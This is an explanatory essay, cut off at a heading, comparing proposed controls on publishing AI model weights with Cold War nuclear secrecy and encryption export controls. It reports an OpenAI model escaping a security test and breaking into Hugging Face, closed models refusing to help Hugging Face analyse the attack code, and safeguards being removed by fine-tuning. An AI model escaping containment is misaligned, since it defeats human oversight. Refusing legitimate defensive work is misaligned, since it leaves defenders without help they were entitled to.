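# Publishing the weights of powerful AI models: the comparison with Cold War controls on nuclear weapons and encryption

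## Model weights, and the two historical comparisons

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Meta, OpenAI, the French company Mistral and several Chinese companies have published such models. As models have grown more capable, people have argued over whether governments should restrict publication of the weights, and both sides draw comparisons with the Cold War and its aftermath. Those who want restrictions compare publishing a powerful model with handing out nuclear weapons. Their opponents point to the American government's failed attempt, over several decades, to control encryption as a munition. Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them.

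### What weights are

To run a language model, software turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies and adds them together with the model's weights through many layers, and calculates a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word. Two models with the same layout can differ enormously in ability because each model's weights store what it has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different parts of its input.

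Training sets these numbers, which start out random. The developer's computers feed the model a passage of text, compare its prediction of the next word with the real one, calculate whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error, and adjust all the weights accordingly. They repeat this over trillions of words. Later rounds train the model to answer usefully and to refuse some requests. Training takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months, and developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

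Training a model produces a file of weights. When the Chinese company Moonshot published its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the 2.8 trillion weights made a download of 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). The file fits on an ordinary consumer hard drive and takes about three and a half hours to download over a gigabit internet connection. Running a model of that size is harder because the computer has to keep the weights in fast memory, but anyone with the money can rent the hardware. Fine-tuning, which means further training to change how an existing model behaves, needs only a small fraction of the data and computing power used in the original training.

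### From closed to open

A company may keep a model entirely to itself, offer it through a website or app, let programmers call it from their own software through a programming interface (an API), or let customers fine-tune it on the company's servers. In all these arrangements the weights stay with the company, and the model counts as closed. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, define a closed model as one where the user puts text in, a hidden procedure works on it, and text comes out. They call a model open-weight when the developer supplies the complete weights, a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input.

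Full open source goes further than publishing the weights. In software, the term means that outsiders can study and rebuild the whole product. For a model, that would also require the training code and training data. Most models that their makers call "open" come without these, so people can run and modify them but could not recreate them from scratch.

Many published models also come with a copyright licence that sets conditions. Moonshot's licence for an earlier model, K2, required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. Such terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence expressly forbade such use, and they conclude that possession of the weights matters more for governance than the wording of the licence.

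### What the developer loses and the user gains

A company that serves a closed model handles every request to it. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, screens requests automatically for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. It can also fix a flaw for every user by updating the model on its servers, or retire the model.

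Publishing the weights ends all of this. A developer can release a safety filter with the weights, but users can easily disable it, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out. The same paper counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. (Closed models have a milder form of this problem, since clever prompts can sometimes get past their refusals.) Özcan and colleagues also describe research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often missed the change.

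The developer also cannot take the file back. A hosting site such as Hugging Face, where most open-weight models appear, can delete its copy, which will stop casual users but won't remove the copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. Hardly anyone disputes this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the spread of risk after a release irreversible. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote on 27 July 2026 that released weights "cannot be withdrawn". Three days earlier, a group of companies had published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging Washington to leave open weights alone. The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI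 later signed it. The two sides disagree about what follows from irreversibility.

Open weights appeal to users largely because the developer loses control of the model. A developer can change a closed model overnight, but a downloaded copy stays the same. Michaelov and colleagues note that accuracy at telling whether a number is prime shifted by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. Both versions of one of those models are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the experiment. With a downloaded model, researchers can also read the probabilities behind its answers and examine its internal workings, which a chat window does not show. Businesses pay less, run the model on their own machines and keep sensitive data at home. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, argues that only open weights make an AI truly its user's property,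 and accepts that nobody can then block criminals from using it.

### Export controls

The legal tool in both historical comparisons is the export control, a rule that requires a government licence before goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreign countries or persons. "Licence" here means official permission for a particular transfer, not the copyright licence that comes with a model. The exporter states what is going where and to whom, and officials approve the transfer, refuse it or attach conditions.

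American law also treats sharing controlled knowledge with a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". An engineer in Ohio who shows controlled designs to a French colleague has, for legal purposes, exported them to France. In June 2026 the American government applied controls this broad to two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The software-security company Corgea noted in July 2026 that the order shut out every foreign national, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees.

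This system is poorly suited to publication. A company that posts weights on the internet makes them available in every country at once, to people it cannot identify, so licensing particular recipients makes no sense. Requiring a licence comes close to forbidding publication. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work for open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

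### The nuclear comparison

Vinod Khosla, a technology investor who co-founded Sun Microsystems, gave the comparison its best-known form on 2 March 2024. Marc Andreessen, a fellow investor, had accused him of lobbying to ban open-source AI research. Khosla replied, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?", referring to the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. He added that AI was the more serious matter for national security. *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) records the exchange and notes that Khosla's firm had invested $50 million in OpenAI. Andreessen had a stake too, and his firm later signed the Nvidia letter. *If You Want Something, Try To Make It Happen* (Joaquin, 2024) introduces a talk from that December in which Khosla returned to the parallel.

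Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, makes a version of the nuclear comparison that focuses instead on criminals. *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre) quotes him as saying that open-sourcing big models is "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio ...", a chain of electronics shops. *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI* (Buntz, 2024) covers an August 2024 speech in which he explained why. Training a large model can cost more than $100 million, which most criminal gangs can't afford, but once a company publishes the weights, a gang has to pay only for fine-tuning. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he extends the worry from cyberattacks to engineered diseases, with which a single person could do enormous harm.

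In its strongest form, the argument is that some models will give their users the means to kill on a very large scale. The cost of producing those means, as with a bomb, keeps them from most people. Publication removes that barrier for everyone, immediately and permanently, so control is possible only before release. The argument also assumes that defence is difficult, since an attack that others could easily stop would not justify so much control. Amodei supports this assumption, though he doesn't use the nuclear imagery and opposes a ban on open weights. He argues that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas building defences would take years at best.

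Khosla was worried about China and wanted to protect an American lead, while Hinton fears criminals and lone attackers. The difference matters for policy. Amodei separates these dangers and argues that open weights affect only misuse, the kind Hinton fears, because a hostile government could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army.

In 2024 Khosla's question concerned what American companies might give away. By August 2026 Francis (2026), the head of an AI company that serves police forces, was writing in *Palladium* magazine about Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had been given away. He judged it roughly as powerful as a closed American model that Washington was treating as "something just shy of a nuclear weapon". Arms-control specialists have also begun to apply their own vocabulary to open-source AI. Lopez Conte (2026), in *Open-source AI and its implications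 for international security*, published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, writes of its "proliferation" among malicious groups.

### The encryption comparison

Andreessen's reply to Khosla on 3 March 2024 contained both comparisons. He first accepted the nuclear one for the sake of argument. If AI were like atomic technology in 1943, its laboratories would need armed guards, vetted staff and constant internal surveillance, whereas he thought Chinese spies could easily get into the existing ones. He then called the premise absurd, writing, "AI isn't nukes, it's math." Campaigners had said much the same about encryption a generation earlier.

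In the 1990s the American government still classed strong encryption as a munition and required an arms-export licence to ship it abroad. Privacy campaigners and software companies fought the rules in what people now call the crypto wars, and the government relaxed the controls. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil-liberties group, brought one of the legal challenges. In a June 2026 essay against the order on Anthropic's models, it argued that courts in the 1990s recognised software as a way of conveying ideas and know-how, which the constitution protects as speech, and that limits on access to AI models raise the same concerns. EFF accepts that the cybersecurity risks may eventually justify limited rules, so long as these are rational and even-handed.

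Corgea makes the practical case bluntly, saying "We already ran this experiment." Activists printed encryption code on T-shirts, and the programmer Phil Zimmermann spent three years under criminal investigation after his email-encryption program spread across the internet. Determined adversaries could still build or buy strong encryption. The rules held back the companies that obeyed them, but not attackers, who Corgea says were never going to apply for an export licence.

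Peter Van Valkenburgh considers people defending against cyberattacks in *America Should Out-Open China*, an essay from the same summer for Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group. He describes a break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI model that had escaped from a security test. When Hugging Face investigated, the closed models it tried refused to process the attack code, so it completed the investigation with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model running on its own machines. Van Valkenburgh compares this to the Clipper chip, a 1990s government design that would have encrypted communications but given officials a way to read them. Criminals would never have chosen to use the chip, so only law-abiding people would have had the weaker protection.

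The strong version of the comparison makes two claims, one about feasibility and one about rights. The first is that information that is easy to copy will reach determined adversaries whatever the law says, so controls mostly restrict the people who comply. The second is that a government that forbids publication is also restricting speech. *Model Panic*, from the Washington think tank R Street, turns the feasibility claim into a test of whether closing off one provider controls the capability itself or only who can get it easily.

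EFF and Corgea were both writing about closed models, and their argument does not carry over to open weights unchanged. Corgea admits that a model sold as a service has "a real chokepoint", because the company can cut people off, and that this makes restrictions on it easier to enforce than those on encryption ever were. With open weights, the developer is a chokepoint only until it posts the file.

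### What an analogy has to show

People who argue from analogy expect a new case to turn out like an old one because the two share some feature. The argument works only if that feature caused the old outcome. If encryption controls collapsed mainly because foreign companies sold equivalent products, then it hardly matters that weights are "math" too. It matters more whether others have weights as good. Similarly, a model's destructive power, however great, is no reason to think that controls on models would hold if nuclear controls have held, as far as they have, because bomb material is so hard to make.

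The comparisons also do not strictly contradict each other, because they address different questions. The nuclear comparison is mainly about how dangerous the technology is, while the encryption comparison is mainly about whether a control can work and whether a free country may impose it. A model could be as dangerous as Hinton fears and as hard to contain as Corgea expects. In that case a ban would fail, and governments would do better to put their effort into defences.

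Six questions bring the argument down to features that one can check in each historical case and then in the case of weights.

1. What is scarce? A control needs something to hold on to, such as a material, a machine, rare expertise or a very large sum of money. If the scarce thing is needed only to make the first copy, a control has to act before that copy gets out.
2. Can access be withdrawn? A government or company that can take a thing back can afford to allow it and correct mistakes later. Where it cannot, the first decision is also the last.
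3. Is there an equivalent abroad? Export lawyers call this foreign availability. If buyers can get the same thing from a country outside the control, the rule costs domestic producers their sales and denies adversaries little.
4. Does the thing serve defence as well as attack? A restriction on something that defenders need has a cost in security, which may be larger than the benefit. The speed of each side counts too, since a defence that arrives years after the attack is of limited use.
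5. Can a breach be detected? Inspectors can sometimes weigh a stockpile or notice a large building. A rule whose violations leave no trace depends on the goodwill of the people it binds.
6. Is publication legally protected? In the United States the First Amendment limits what the government may stop people from publishing, and a control that works well on a machine may be unlawful when officials apply it to a text.

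## Nuclear weapons: secret designs and guarded material

Since 1945 governments have tried to stop nuclear weapons from spreading by keeping knowledge secret and by guarding the explosive material and the machines that produce it. These two controls have very different records, although Khosla treats them as one when he asks about open-sourcing the Manhattan Project. Despite American secrecy, the Soviet Union obtained the design of the first bombs before the Second World War ended. Control of the material has sometimes failed badly, but it still limits who can build a bomb.

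The material matters because it is hard to make. A bomb needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the fissile kind. A country must either enrich uranium, usually by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges, or make plutonium in a reactor and extract it from the spent fuel. Both routes require large plants, years of work and a great deal of money.

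### Keeping the knowledge secret

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before anyone had built a bomb. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard began urging colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. A French team published anyway, but by 1940 American physicists were holding papers back. In 1942 a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that the papers had stopped and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One concludes that Szilard's campaign had limited or ambiguous success at best, though it probably helped prepare the way for later censorship.

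On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published an official account of the bomb project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report explained the physics of fission and how American factories had produced uranium and plutonium, but left out how the bombs worked. The historian Alex Wellerstein argues in *Restricted Data* (2021) that the report was partly a tool of secrecy. Thousands of people who had worked on the bomb wanted to talk about it, and the report let them discuss what Smyth had printed but nothing else. It also showed foreign governments which production methods worked, and a Russian translation appeared early in 1946.

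In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" along with data on producing fissile material and using it for power. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, no matter who thinks of it, until the government decides to release it. Officials call such information "born classified". The rule probably can't bind a private citizen who works from public sources under the First Amendment, but the courts didn't settle the question in 1979, when the government tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb.

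Secrecy did not keep the design from the Soviet Union for long. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, before the Americans had tested it. The Soviet Union exploded a close copy in August 1949. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from this spying that even an AI laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas, and that rivals would stay close behind.

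The American government then deliberately released much of the knowledge. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers share the peaceful uses of the atom, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 let private companies into the field. At a conference in Geneva the following year, scientists from dozens of countries presented more than a thousand papers, many of them on recently secret subjects, including reactor design and the chemistry of extracting plutonium. Governments hoped to separate knowledge useful for electricity from knowledge useful for weapons. Knowledge of how to produce nuclear material can never be fully separated this way, because a reactor that generates power also makes plutonium.

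### The Nth Country Experiment

By 1964 a good deal of the relevant physics was in public libraries. To find out how much this mattered, the Livermore laboratory in California, one of the two American centres that designed nuclear weapons, hired physicists who had just finished their doctorates and asked them to design a bomb from published sources alone. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment because, after France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, analysts worried about the "Nth country", meaning whichever came next. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes government records, has released redacted versions of the laboratory's reports.

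David Dobson and David Pipkorn began work in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to produce a credible design for a weapon that a small country could build in small numbers and that would have a "militarily significant" explosion. They could use open literature and run calculations on the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because a member's reaction in conversation might have revealed that they were on the right track. They still needed security clearances, since any weapon design they produced would automatically be classified.

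Livermore expected the work to take a year, but it took about three, and the laboratory put the total effort at three person-years. The design went through a "hypothetical test" in April 1967, after which Dobson and Selden toured Washington and the weapons laboratories briefing officials. They learned the result only after their final briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. The device was too big for a missile, but an aircraft or a truck could have carried it.

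The result is strong evidence that secrecy about the basic design was a weak barrier by the mid-1960s, but nobody built the device, so the verdict rests on the judgement of Livermore's experts. Frank doubted that any three physicists could have managed it, and placed these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew from the start that a bomb could work, which the Manhattan Project's scientists had not known.

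More importantly, the experiment tested only the design. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country had explosives plants, workshops and plutonium. Without plutonium, the country could not have built a bomb even with the finished design. According to a costing in the report, plutonium production would be the major expense, at roughly $60 million for the facilities and another $10 million a year to run them with several hundred staff, in 1960s dollars.

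Frank thought that people overrated documents. He argued that understanding is much harder to pass on than blueprints, though many had believed after the war that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper. Historians of technology call what blueprints leave out tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by working alongside others who already have it. The American government still sees value in keeping designs secret. When officials released the Livermore reports, they blacked out even the list of published books and articles that the physicists had read. The National Security Archive, which campaigns against excessive secrecy, finds it hard to fault the principle that design information deserves special protection.

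### The plans of 1946

Some American officials doubted very early that secrecy would be enough. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran the government's wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not monopolize the raw materials. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how this advice grew into a proposal for international ownership of the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry.

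The most detailed version was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, named after the two officials who chaired the work, though the physicist Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who drafted it. The consultants believed that inspectors could not reliably police national nuclear programmes. The report therefore proposed that a United Nations agency own the world's uranium mines, refineries and fissile material, and have a monopoly on every activity with a military use. Countries could still run power stations on fuel from the agency. The agency would spread its own plants across several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages. According to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme relied on transparency and cooperative security rather than immediate punishment, and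 so depended on the Soviet Union's cooperation.

The plan rested partly on the consultants' mistaken belief that the agency could "denature" its fuel so that nobody could use it in weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this is not possible. Refusal training in open-weight models has a similar weakness, because users can undo it.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to represent the United States, presented a revised plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," he began (Williams 2005). Baruch's changes made the plan much less attractive to Moscow. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no power could veto. He also wanted the plan to start with a survey of Soviet resources, when the United States would have given up almost nothing and could still back out.

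Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every country would ban atomic weapons and destroy its stocks within three months, the Security Council veto would remain, and each state would punish violations under its own laws. Only the United States had any bombs, so it would have had to disarm first. When the commission voted on Baruch's plan in December, ten members supported it and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949.

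Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail. The two governments mistrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda, so it is hard to say that a fairer plan would have succeeded. According to one analysis that Hatz reviews, the terms mattered more, and Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. If that is right, an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead would meet the same response. Lilienthal eventually doubted the whole approach. Zaidi writes in *Technological Internationalism and World Order* that Lilienthal accepted that he and the other experts had been wrong in the 1940s about what atomic energy would become.

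### Inspectors and suppliers

Governments eventually built more modest controls. Countries kept their own nuclear material, and inspectors checked what they did with it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, gave its inspectors a much larger role. Under the treaty, the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other country that joined agreed not to have nuclear weapons and to accept inspection, and in return could have civilian nuclear technology. About 190 countries have joined.

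Inspection is largely accounting. A government declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors count the containers, weigh them and measure their radiation, then fit seals and cameras so they can tell on their next visit whether anyone has moved anything. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium, which is at least one-fifth uranium-235. The agency aims to detect within about a month if that much unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium goes missing, so that other governments have some chance to act before it becomes a weapon.

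This works only for material that inspectors know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret enrichment programme while they were regularly visiting its declared sites. The IAEA has since sought wider rights to look for undeclared activity, and many countries have granted them.

Suppliers had to coordinate as well. In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year, the main exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on common rules. They became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group now has 48 members, which agree to sell listed equipment and material only under conditions such as IAEA inspection. Acting together reduces the problem of foreign availability.

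At a press conference in March 1963, President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Controls on material are not the only reason the number stayed low. Many countries that could have built a bomb, such as Germany and Japan, had American protection and faced American pressure not to build one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a long study of chips as a means of controlling AI, says the controls on material are "likely" part of why nobody has committed an act of nuclear terrorism.

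The worst known leak came through Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the early 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch company that served a European uranium-enrichment consortium, and he took home centrifuge designs and the names of parts suppliers. Pakistan used both to build its enrichment plant. Khan and his associates then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, with parts from workshops in several countries. In October 2003 American, British, German and Italian authorities intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and the network collapsed within months.

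Khan's career shows that centrifuge designs can matter more than bomb designs. Libya got both from his network. When it gave up its programme at the end of 2003, it handed over bomb drawings and thousands of centrifuge components, but it had assembled only a few small groups of centrifuges and had not enriched enough uranium for a weapon. Pakistan succeeded after years of sustained work by skilled engineers.

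### Design, material or weapon?

Weights most obviously resemble a bomb design, because both are information that is easy to copy and impossible to recall. Lack of a design has rarely been what kept a country from building a bomb, so the nuclear record would be fairly comforting if weights resembled designs in that respect too. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that they don't. Someone with scientific information about nuclear weapons would not seriously undermine the non-proliferation regime, it says, whereas someone with published weights and a moderate knowledge of machine learning can skip the enormous computing power needed for training. The paper therefore sees "no obvious parallels" in nuclear history to the release of weights.

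In terms of cost, weights are closer to enriched uranium, because a long and expensive process yields a small, valuable product. An enrichment plant turns tonnes of natural uranium into kilograms of enriched uranium. Hinton's worry about criminal gangs rests on this similarity. But a country that gives away 25 kilograms of enriched uranium has 25 fewer, and the recipient cannot turn them into 50. Anyone can copy published weights, and no government has ever had to guard nuclear material that could be copied.

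Hinton's image of bombs on sale at an electronics shop goes further and treats the model as a finished weapon. How well this fits depends on the harm. In a cyberattack, a capable model running on rented computers may be able to carry out most of the attack itself. In biology, it can only give advice. Its user still has to obtain materials, work in a laboratory and avoid mistakes, so some of the barrier that stopped Libya remains. Amodei would reply that the materials for a biological weapon, unlike plutonium, are easy to get. If so, the remaining barrier is mostly skill, the tacit knowledge that Frank thought blueprints could not convey. A model that can answer questions, analyze a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong might convey more of this knowledge than a blueprint can. Nuclear history cannot settle how much more, so researchers have to measure it.

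The comparison with a weapon also leaves out what most people do with models. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that use specific, unevenly distributed materials. That made it possible to separate civilian uses from military ones. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to less than five per cent, which cannot explode, so a supplier can sell a country reactor fuel without selling it material for a bomb. But the same model weights that help a company find security flaws in its own software also help a thief find them.

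### Chips as the new uranium

Weights may have no good nuclear counterpart, but the chips that produce them might. The fullest argument for this is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect the great powers to keep each other from dominating AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Terrorists and small hostile states are less predictable, so the strategy is to deny them the means to do harm.

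Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Chips are physical objects, few companies can make the most advanced ones, and computing power matters to a model much as the quantity of fissile material matters to a bomb. They cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used for a model and its scores on standard tests. Sellers would need licences that identify each chip and its recipient. Inspectors, helped by cameras in data centres, would check that the chips were still where the buyer had said. Chips could have one advantage over uranium, since manufacturers can design them to report their location and shut down if someone moves them without permission.

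The authors recognise that none of this helps once a sufficiently dangerous model is public. They call such weights "irreversibly proliferated" and think publishing them may be far worse than letting a rival superpower steal them, because terrorists are more likely than governments to make biological weapons. They therefore propose an international ban on publishing models above certain levels of ability, for example those as capable as an expert virologist. They do not propose banning open weights in general, and they present non-proliferation as a way to gain time for better defences.

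Physics sets the rough amount of material a bomb needs, so the IAEA has been able to use the same significant quantities for decades. The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling as developers find more efficient methods. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* accepts that controls on chips may therefore delay people from getting a capability but not prevent it. A regulator who set a comparable threshold for chips would have to keep lowering it, and would catch more ordinary businesses each time.

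Chips are also used more like centrifuges than like uranium, because a chip that has trained one model can train another. People can also use chips without possessing them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden White House, pointed out that no law stopped Chinese companies from training models on American cloud services. He also described how they get by with less computing power through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Uranium enrichment has no equivalent of this. McGuire still favours the controls. He estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, can produce only about four per cent as much computing power in a year as Nvidia, and thinks the shortage will hurt more as models grow.

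Chips are also harder to detect than plutonium because they give off no radiation for border guards to pick up. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that satellites can easily spot undeclared data centres, which may be true of the largest ones. The Modern War Institute at West Point argues that the models themselves are hard to detect too. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet test on paper filters. No similar method would reveal that a rival had trained a dangerous model, and governments might argue for a long time about whether a particular model was dangerous enough to count.

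If a company broke a ban on publishing weights, the violation would be public, probably within minutes, but by then inspectors could do nothing. IAEA inspection is useful because it takes time to build a bomb from stolen material. Someone who downloads a model can start using it the same day, so a ban on publication would need testing before release. It would also need a measure of danger that stays accurate after other people modify the model, and nobody can measure a model's skill at virology the way inspectors weigh plutonium.

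Chip controls may still have some value after a model's weights are released. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments could enforce a ban on certain kinds of AI research. It notes that anyone who wanted to automate the banned work would usually need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model, and it treats limits on the spread of weights as a second line of defence. Nuclear controls are similar, because a weapon design is of little use without fissile material. But chip controls only limit uses that need a lot of computing power, such as running thousands of copies of a model at once. They would do little to stop someone who wants advice on a virus, which takes only one copy.

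Hatz also lists more general objections to the comparison: AI is a general-purpose technology, private companies develop it, it changes quickly, and people disagree about its dangers in a way that they did not about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Hatz still defends the comparison because its most useful lessons can be negative ones, which show that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI.

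### Who would have to agree

Sebastian Mallaby, who hosts the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, thinks the Non-Proliferation Treaty could still serve as a model. He proposes that the United States and China agree that powerful open weights are dangerous, then offer AI to every other country on condition that nobody publishes the weights. Under the treaty, countries similarly get civilian nuclear technology in return for promising not to build weapons. He says a ban by the United States alone would be pointless if Chinese companies kept publishing good models.

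McGuire shares his concern about open weights but doubts that Beijing would keep such a bargain. He says that Chinese officials see arms control as something the United States used to defeat the Soviet Union, and points out that China did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. He would rather the United States protect its lead first and negotiate later, though he agrees that no government wants a public model that makes biological weapons easy to build. He adds that any American law against publishing models would conflict with free-speech protections.

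Washington and Moscow cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons throughout the later Cold War while pointing thousands of warheads at each other, so rivalry alone does not rule out an agreement. But according to one study in Hatz's review, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and each saw a benefit in keeping others out. AI, on the same account, is unlikely to have an equivalent until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like. Nuclear weapons were also easier to control than model weights, because in 1968 a country that wanted a bomb still had to build a reactor or an enrichment plant, whatever its scientists had read.

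## Encryption as a munition, 1976 to 2000

Unlike nuclear weapons, encryption requires no scarce material such as plutonium. A competent programmer who has read the right paper can write a working encryption program on an ordinary computer, and anyone can copy it. The American government still tried to slow the spread of encryption for about 25 years, first by pressuring academics and then by requiring export licences. It dropped most of these controls in January 2000. The controls did delay the use of strong encryption, as the government intended, although opponents of AI restrictions cite the episode as a plain failure.

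### Public-key cryptography and the Meyer letter

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the American government's own, had most of the country's expertise in cryptography. Encryption relies on a secret number, the key, and two people who wanted to correspond had to agree on one beforehand, if necessary by courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University removed that need by describing public-key cryptography, in which each person has two mathematically linked keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the owner of the private key can decrypt it. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, which became the best-known version.

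NSA regarded the idea of public-key cryptography as classified, but accepted that Diffie and Hellman had developed it without using secret material. Mathematicians at GCHQ, NSA's British counterpart, had made much the same discovery a few years earlier. GCHQ kept this secret until 1997, two decades after the idea became public.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to the institute that publishing articles on encryption could break the arms-export rules. Hellman's group was about to present its work at an IEEE symposium. Meyer gave only a home address but turned out to work for NSA, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The symposium went ahead, and the government took no action. Some professors presented their graduate students' papers so that the universities would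 back them legally. Admiral Bobby Inman, then NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

NSA did intervene officially in other cases. It imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, but later lifted it. In 1980 it offered to take over funding of unclassified cryptography research from the National Science Foundation, which would have let it review every proposal to see whether the work should be secret. The White House decided that both agencies would fund the work. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study by a committee of experts, describes these episodes. The study later became central to the export debate.

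The agency also asked Congress for a law limiting publication but did not get one, according to The Encryption Compendium, an online collection of summaries. It settled for researchers' cooperation instead. In 1981 a study group that the American Council on Education had formed at NSA's request recommended a two-year trial in which researchers would voluntarily send NSA their papers before publication. The scheme continued after the trial. The National Research Council, which dates the scheme's start to 1980, found that NSA had asked for only a few changes and saw no lasting chilling effect on research. A law-review article, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, judged the scheme a failure, though both assessments could fit a review that stopped almost nothing.

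### Forty bits and fifty-six

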